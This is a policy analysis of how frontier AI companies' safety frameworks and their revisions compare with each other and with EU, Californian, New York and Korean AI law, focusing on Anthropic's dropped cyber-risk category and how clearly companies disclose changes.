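In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic listed cyber operations as an ability that could pose serious risks, but wrote that the right threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". Version 3.0, from February 2026, does not list them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes this as dropping the category without resolving the question Anthropic had put off. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear risks, and did not explain any of these removals in version 3.0. They note that cyber operations had never been a formal category, only an ability under "active assessment". Anthropic had therefore dropped a promise to keep looking into the danger, which is less serious than dropping a threshold.

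The entry has not returned. Version 3.4, from 8 July 2026, was still the newest in METR's *Published company policies* in November 2026. Its four thresholds cover known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated R&D, but not cyberattacks.

This seems to contradict the Frontier Model Forum, which has said that the framework of every member, including Anthropic, identifies cyber threats. That was true of version 2.2 if an ability under investigation counts as an identified threat. It is true of Anthropic today only if the statement also covers the separate document that the company publishes to meet its legal duties. Anthropic's main policy does not require stronger safeguards for a model that is good at hacking, though the Forum's statement could be read to imply that it does.

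Evidence about the danger has grown since the removal. Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and Anthropic rates such models as nearly as good as the best human experts at finding software flaws and using them in attacks. The company also sorted 13,873 observations of malicious activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. All of them fitted, but the catalogue had no entry for an AI system directing an operation without human help, which was what set the most dangerous attackers apart.

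Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes attackers who misused the company's models between December 2025 and August 2026, and tries to measure how much the models added to the speed, scale and depth of their attacks. It argues that the greater danger is AI helping at every stage of an attack, which lets criminals work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources.

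Anthropic was therefore learning about cyber risk, but outside the policy meant to state which risks it tracks. It revised that policy in late April, May and July 2026 without restoring the cyber entry. OpenAI, which kept a cyber threshold, responded differently to similar uncertainty. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber abilities.

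A change in Anthropic's definition of catastrophe may explain the omission. In 2023 the company's examples of catastrophic harm were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By February 2026 it used the term for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A wave of cyberattacks that cost $300 billion and killed nobody would have met the old definition, but perhaps not the new one. Williams and Freund also suspect Anthropic no longer considers the dropped risks likely to be catastrophic. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but he calls the omission "odd, even now" and thinks that in practice the company has to deal with them.

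If this explanation is right, Anthropic raised the level of harm that qualifies for its framework, and cyberattacks fell below it even as models became better at them. A company can have good reasons to concentrate on the worst outcomes, but that decision depends on its priorities, and testing a model's hacking skill could not have settled it.

### Can readers see what changed?

Companies could be learning from evidence but reporting it badly. Zhu measured how much of each revision a reader could discover from the company's own account of it, using the 710 commitments in his twelve pairs of versions. He counted as a commitment any statement in which a company bound itself to a practice, from "must" down to "may". He classed a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold or strength, who was responsible, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result.

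For each material change, he then asked whether someone who read only the company's changelog or announcement would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. He could do this for eight of the pairs, since xAI published no account of its four revisions. Of the 392 material changes in those eight pairs, companies announced 140 clearly and left out 118 entirely. For the other 134 they mentioned the type of commitment without making the particular change clear. The strict measure counts everything that was not clearly announced:

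(118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%

The figure is 30% on the lenient measure, which counts only changes that companies left out entirely. The common description of 64% of changes as "silent" can therefore mislead, because for more than half of those changes the company gave readers some indication of where to look.

An indication that a company has edited its thresholds may not be enough to show readers how they changed. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI R&D had referred to progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. In the next version, Google DeepMind removed the number and compared progress with "historical rates". Its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened", so readers would have known that it had edited the thresholds, but would hardly have guessed that this one had become vaguer.

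Anthropic's account of version 3.0 left 58 of 86 material changes unclear, and it did not mention 27 of those at all. One of the 27 was the removal of Anthropic's promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. The list had included cyber operations. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening other commitments, but not this one. The company publishes marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, which was the largest.

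Zhu classed 75% of changes to existing commitments as weakening, removing or relocating them. This figure excludes the 173 commitments that companies added. If those are included, just under half of all material changes made a framework weaker. Meta alone added 57 commitments in 2026, and most of the changes to existing commitments in Google DeepMind's latest revision made them stronger. The results support the claim that companies tend to loosen old commitments, but they don't show that frameworks have become weaker overall, since a new commitment may matter more than several old ones.

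A company may weaken a commitment in good faith because it has learned that an early rule was stricter than necessary. Zhu recorded the direction of each change and did not judge whether the company had a good reason for it. But a company that relaxes a rule because its tests were reassuring should be keen to say so, and companies were less clear about what they weakened than about what they strengthened. Zhu thinks this fits research on organisations that advertise their formal rules and say less about departures from them, though he draws no conclusion about anyone's motives.

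The 64% depends on how finely the commitments are divided. When he grouped changes by section of the document, the share that was not clearly announced fell to 49%. It is also hard to distinguish a clear announcement from a partial one. Two other AI models recoded a sample, and their agreement with his coding on this distinction was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.667. They put the share in that sample at 52% and 55%, against his 58%. Readers probably miss about half of the material changes or somewhat more. Nobody has measured this for, say, banks' risk policies, so it is unclear whether AI companies are unusual.

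### What companies have learned

Biological weapons are the best example of companies learning from evidence about a danger. Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their safeguards in 2025 when their tests could no longer rule it out. But most of this evidence came after the companies had chosen the category, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all tracking biological weapons before any of their models came close to a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI learned from the tests when to act on a risk they already included.

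The tests may also have helped companies narrow the category. OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons as a main category in April 2025, and Anthropic removed them ten months later. Both kept chemical and biological weapons. Perhaps each company found that its models gave little useful help with nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and large facilities. Anthropic may also have followed OpenAI, but without a published reason there is no good way to tell.

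Anthropic responded to test results by adding biological safeguards, but it did not apply them everywhere. It first released a model with the new safeguards in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations for the next eleven months. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report. The danger was probably lower than it would have been with the public, because contractors are a smaller group and the company knows more about them.

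Companies also exchange technical knowledge, for instance through the Frontier Model Forum's work on biological thresholds and at the November 2024 conference. In its policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard reduces an important risk significantly better than its own, and if it could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost. This goes beyond emulation, because Anthropic has to judge whether the safeguard works before copying it. But the promise concerns protections against risks that Anthropic already prioritises, so it gives the company no reason to add a category because a rival has one.

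Much of the best-documented learning is about how to write and run a framework. After its policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It also could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold, although the policy required a sixfold safety margin. It concluded that testing every three months had made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones, and extended the interval to six months. Another company could adopt these practical lessons without repeating the mistakes.

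People disagree about how far this kind of learning can justify a change. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) as mainly a matter of "learning from design flaws". He argues that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. One critic replied in the comments that readers had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the if-then commitments. Karnofsky is right that a first attempt at such a policy was unlikely to last. But Anthropic made the change mainly because it could not count on competitors to take the same precautions, which is a lesson about competition rather than about what models can do.

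Companies can learn from each other how to write frameworks, and so make them more alike, without learning more about the risks the frameworks cover. If several companies copied Anthropic's Risk Reports, as Williams and Freund hope, their documents would share a new structure, but each company could still list the same risks as before. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

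Learning about the risks themselves may be getting harder. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios reported that the company was also less confident in its assessment of its strongest internal model than in its assessments of earlier models, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". When a model gets nearly everything right on a test, a better model can hardly score higher, so the company has to rely more on its own judgement about how dangerous the new one is.

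## How much of the convergence comes from law?

Until the summer of 2025, a developer that left biological weapons or cyberattacks out of its framework broke no law. Since then, rules for advanced AI have taken effect in the European Union, California and South Korea, and New York's will follow on 1 January 2027. The EU and California rules name most of the dangers that company frameworks already covered. Law could therefore explain some of the later convergence, but the companies may also have influenced the laws.

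### Which dangers the laws name

| Instrument | Severe risks named | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | Providers of the most advanced models that choose to sign | Published 10 July 2025; the legal duties behind it began on 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Help with CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, evading control | Mainly large developers of very large models | In force since 1 January 2026 |
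| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk from misuse or loss of control | Mainly large frontier developers | Amended 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | None of the standard categories | Mainly businesses offering "high-impact" AI | In force since 22 January 2026 |

The EU Code is the most detailed. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to assess four "specified systemic risks" and to look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. Automated AI R&D appears in a list of fourteen capabilities that could be a source of risk, not under its own heading, and the definition of loss of control mentions models that create or improve other models.

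Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show by other means that it does, as Zhang and colleagues explain. By 22 July 2025, OpenAI and Mistral had committed to sign, according to MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act’s code of practice for AI models* (2025). Meta refused, citing legal uncertainties, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance* (2025).

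The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and warned that hundreds of models might exceed that threshold within a few years. If the Commission keeps the threshold unchanged, the four categories will apply to developers far behind the frontier.

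California's compute threshold is ten times higher. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a "large frontier developer" as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with "no meaningful human oversight", or evading the control of its developer or user.

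This makires California's cyber category narrower than most companies' versions. Suppose a criminal uses a model to find flaws in a hospital's network, checks each suggestion and launches the attack himself. The model has lowered the barriers to an attack, which the EU Code covers, but a person supervised it throughout, so California's definition probably doesn't apply. A company that took its cyber category from SB 53 alone would have little reason to measure how much its models help human attackers.

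California's SB 53 is stricter than some companies about which risks can be excluded. It excludes risks from information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model (a large model adaptable to many tasks). A developer therefore can't discount a risk because a rival's chatbot already provides the information, as Amazon's and Meta's wording might allow. The statute still leaves each company to define its own thresholds.

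New York's law originally differed more from California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, finds that the final version closely tracks California's statute in many respects. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it aligns some key definitions with California's. Davis Polk (2026), another law firm, describes two tiers of duties, with heavier duties for large frontier developers. The state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them.

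The federal government has opposed such laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Zhang and colleagues point out that only an act of Congress can generally override such state laws. New York finished its amendments three months after the order, and in September 2026 Zhu still described California's duties as binding.

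Korea's AI Basic Act concentrates instead on "high-impact" uses of AI, which could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights, in areas such as health care, energy supply, hiring and lending. A hospital's diagnostic tool can qualify even if its underlying model is weak. The Act also requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computation to manage risks, but it doesn't specifically require them to check for risks from weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Naver's move in 2026 from testing models to reviewing services fits the Act's focus on uses.

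### What changed after July 2025

All twelve companies had published their first framework by 17 February 2025, almost five months before the final EU Code and seven months before California enacted SB 53. No legal duty can explain why those frameworks already overlapped on biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI R&D.

Some companies may have been preparing for a law they expected. The EU had adopted the AI Act in 2024, and the experts spent nine months drafting the Code with feedback from providers. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were finishing their frameworks during that time. But a company writing its framework with the EU's rules in mind would probably have included harmful manipulation, the most distinctive of the Code's four risks. Of the seven frameworks published that February, only NVIDIA's named it.

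Several later revisions fit the legal timetable better:

- Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in September 2025, two months after the Code, though it also cited its own research.
- xAI replaced its "Risk Management Framework" with a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework" on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 required large developers to have a "frontier AI framework".
- Microsoft used to review its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve, and its changelog said the new pace would "align with regulatory obligations".
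- Meta added loss of control in April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect. The Frontier Model Forum had already described autonomy as part of an industry consensus, so the law was not the only possible reason.

Legal language did not always make the frameworks stricter. The EU and California both require an annual review, so Microsoft relaxed its review schedule to that minimum. In June 2026 xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty in the MASK benchmark with a judgement about whether the risk was acceptable and "systemic risk acceptance criteria", a term from the EU Code. Outsiders could check the old limit. The new wording is closer to that of other companies' documents, but it gives readers less to compare.

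The new laws also hadn't increased the number of signatories with a public framework on severe risks by September 2026, more than a year after the EU's duties began. So far, the legal categories have appeared in the frameworks of companies that had already published one.

### METR's template for the EU Code

METR's earlier template, for developers behind the frontier, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberoffence and automated AI R&D. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), last updated on 13 August, five weeks after the EU Code appeared, draws primarily on the Code and secondarily on METR's comparison of company frameworks. A developer that adopts the draft always assesses the Code's four risks, which the draft describes in nearly the Code's words. The draft moves automated AI R&D into loss of control, as one tier of that risk.

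METR took the headings from the Code, but much of the detail from companies and its own research. METR presumes that a model has reached the CBRN tier if it does about as well on biological tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had already added safeguards as a precaution. METR left radiological and nuclear weapons out of the tier, reasoning that radiological weapons would kill relatively few people and that AI could not overcome the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material.

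A model reaches METR's tier for automated AI R&D if it succeeds half the time on realistic machine learning projects that would take an expert at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles researchers' speed. For harmful manipulation, METR instead inserted a note asking the developer to define a measurable tier. Few companies had a manipulation threshold that METR could have borrowed.

In November 2025 METR added California's requirements to the draft, along with a key showing whether each passage derives from the Code, SB 53 or neither. It warned that the draft did not represent its recommendations "absent regulatory requirements". Companies that filled in METR's first template were mostly following other developers, whereas those that fill in the newer draft are following European and Californian law. They may include harmful manipulation as a risk category without having formed their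 own view of how dangerous it is.

### Anthropic's two lists

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. The company said it would use the framework to comply with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and would keep its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go beyond the law or differ from it.

Anthropic's compliance framework closely follows California's SB 53 on procedure. Anthropic promises to publish a changelog with justifications within thirty days of any material update. Zhu found that, apart from the changelog, this promise matches the statute's wording on revisions almost word for word. The framework's list of dangers draws more on Europe. The changelog calls them "systemic risk categories", the EU's term, and the four categories include harmful manipulation, which is not in SB 53.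 Anthropic's first summary had named only cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control. On 2 March 2026 it introduced what it called "nascent" tiers for manipulation.

Six days earlier, Anthropic had released version 3.0 of its voluntary policy, which dropped the earlier references to cyber operations and to radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had the same models and evidence for both documents, but only the one it wrote for regulators lists cyberattacks and manipulation. This is the best evidence that law affects which risks a developer lists. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Anthropic may have felt free to drop cyber operations from the voluntary policy because the regulatory document covered them. Without any law, the voluntary list might have been longer.

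The thresholds moved in the opposite direction, from the voluntary policy to the legal compliance framework. In July 2026 Anthropic revised the framework's tier for automated R&D to match version 3.4 of the policy. So the company still decides for itself when a model is dangerous enough to need more protection.

Anthropic had argued in December that SB 53 would ensure companies couldn't quietly abandon their commitments later. Two months later, it removed cyber operations from its voluntary policy without explanation. SB 53 requires a company to justify material changes to its frontier AI framework, but Anthropic had designated the other document as that framework. Zhu also found no sign that the law made revisions clearer across the industry. Companies left 60% of material changes unclear in three revisions before 2026, and 67% in five revisions after SB 53 took effect. Eight revisions are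 too few to attribute the difference to the law.

In California, a company that breaks its own published framework can be penalized up to $1 million per violation. This gives developers a reason to put modest promises in the legal document and keep ambitious ones elsewhere. Anthropic hasn't said this was its motive, and its Transparency Hub (2026) presents the two documents together under its voluntary commitments.

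### Did company frameworks shape the laws?

California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that they were building on company practice. They wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Secure AI Project, a sponsor of the bill, said the duty to publish and follow a safety protocol was in line with companies' existing voluntary commitments, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Anthropic endorsed the bill on similar grounds and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with comparable practices. Sponsors and supporters had an interest in making the bill look undemanding, but the legislature made much the same claim in the statute.

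The list of dangers in SB 53 came from a group of experts that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Their June 2025 report named "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". The office of Senator Scott Wiener, SB 53's author, quoted that passage, and one of the statute's sixteen findings repeats the same three dangers. None of the findings mentions Seoul, but the experts had probably read the companies' frameworks, which could still have influenced the list indirectly.

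The bill's wording moved closer to the industry's as it went through the legislature. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), September 2025 amendments meant to address opponents' concerns renamed "safety and security protocols" as "frontier AI frameworks", the name Meta had used for its own document in February. The same round of amendments removed independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

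SB 53's definition of catastrophe also resembles Anthropic's from 2023. Both combine a number of deaths with an amount of financial damage, and both require the model to have contributed to the harm. California's numbers are far lower, though. Anthropic's financial example was at least two hundred times the statutory figure, so if the drafters borrowed the structure, they still chose their own thresholds.

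Europe's risk categories can be traced to governments. The Code says its four risks take account of "international approaches" and cites recital 110 of the AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in March 2024, two months before Seoul. That recital already covers CBRN risks, offensive cyber capabilities, problems of control, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The White House commitments of July 2023, the Hiroshima code, the recital and the final Code all refer to "barriers to entry" for weapons and to "vulnerability discovery" in cyberattacks. The same wording in four successive texts is good evidence of copying, and none of that copying required the Seoul pledge or a company's framework. Companies were still involved, since seven of them agreed to the White House text.

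The influence of company frameworks is easier to see in the kind of document the Code requires. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Code, unlike the Act, also requires them to set tiers of risk in advance and attach safeguards to each. Several developers had been publishing documents of that kind for months or years by the time the experts began drafting the Code. Williams and Freund describe the company frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. This seems right about the documents' structure, but it overstates the frameworks' influence if it includes the list of risks.

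### Would legislators have chosen these dangers anyway?

On one view, the pledge mattered mainly because it led to legislation. Companies agreed to publish frameworks, enough of them did so for publication to look normal, and legislators then made it compulsory. On another view, legislators would have identified the same dangers without Seoul, because they read the same research and listened to the same experts.

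The dates favour the second view on the choice of risks. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the pledge. The bill covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes committed by autonomous models, and it would have required developers to write a safety protocol. China's standards committee named similar dangers in a draft the same month. Legislators and officials on three continents had named most of the risks before any company signed at Seoul, though they drew on overlapping sources.

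The bridge argument is more plausible for the duty to publish. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Seven companies published their first framework in between, most of them close to the Seoul deadline. These frameworks made it easier to call the practice an industry best practice, and harder for a large developer to argue that writing one was impractical. But SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047, and it had the governor's own expert report behind it. Any of these could explain why he signed. Even after the pledge, the industry was divided over the bill. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer the Assembly committee named as a supporter.

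California also left out the strongest part of the pledge, the promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it reviews risks before deployment, but not to hold back a model because of those risks. The state can enforce a promise to do so only if the company puts one in its frontier AI framework. The EU Code comes closer to the pledge, since a signatory that finds a risk unacceptable has to add safeguards and assess the model again.

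Once one jurisdiction had a law, others could copy it. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York rewrote its act along similar lines within six months. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the EU Code might shape expectations worldwide, and DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 covers much the same four risks. Agreement between these texts is therefore weak evidence that each legislature or company judged the dangers for itself.

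Law may matter more for keeping a risk category than for introducing it. Anthropic still covers cyberattacks in the document it wrote for regulators in California and Europe, whose rules name cyberattacks. Korean law names neither of the dangers that Naver dropped in 2026, and Naver has no second public document that covers them.
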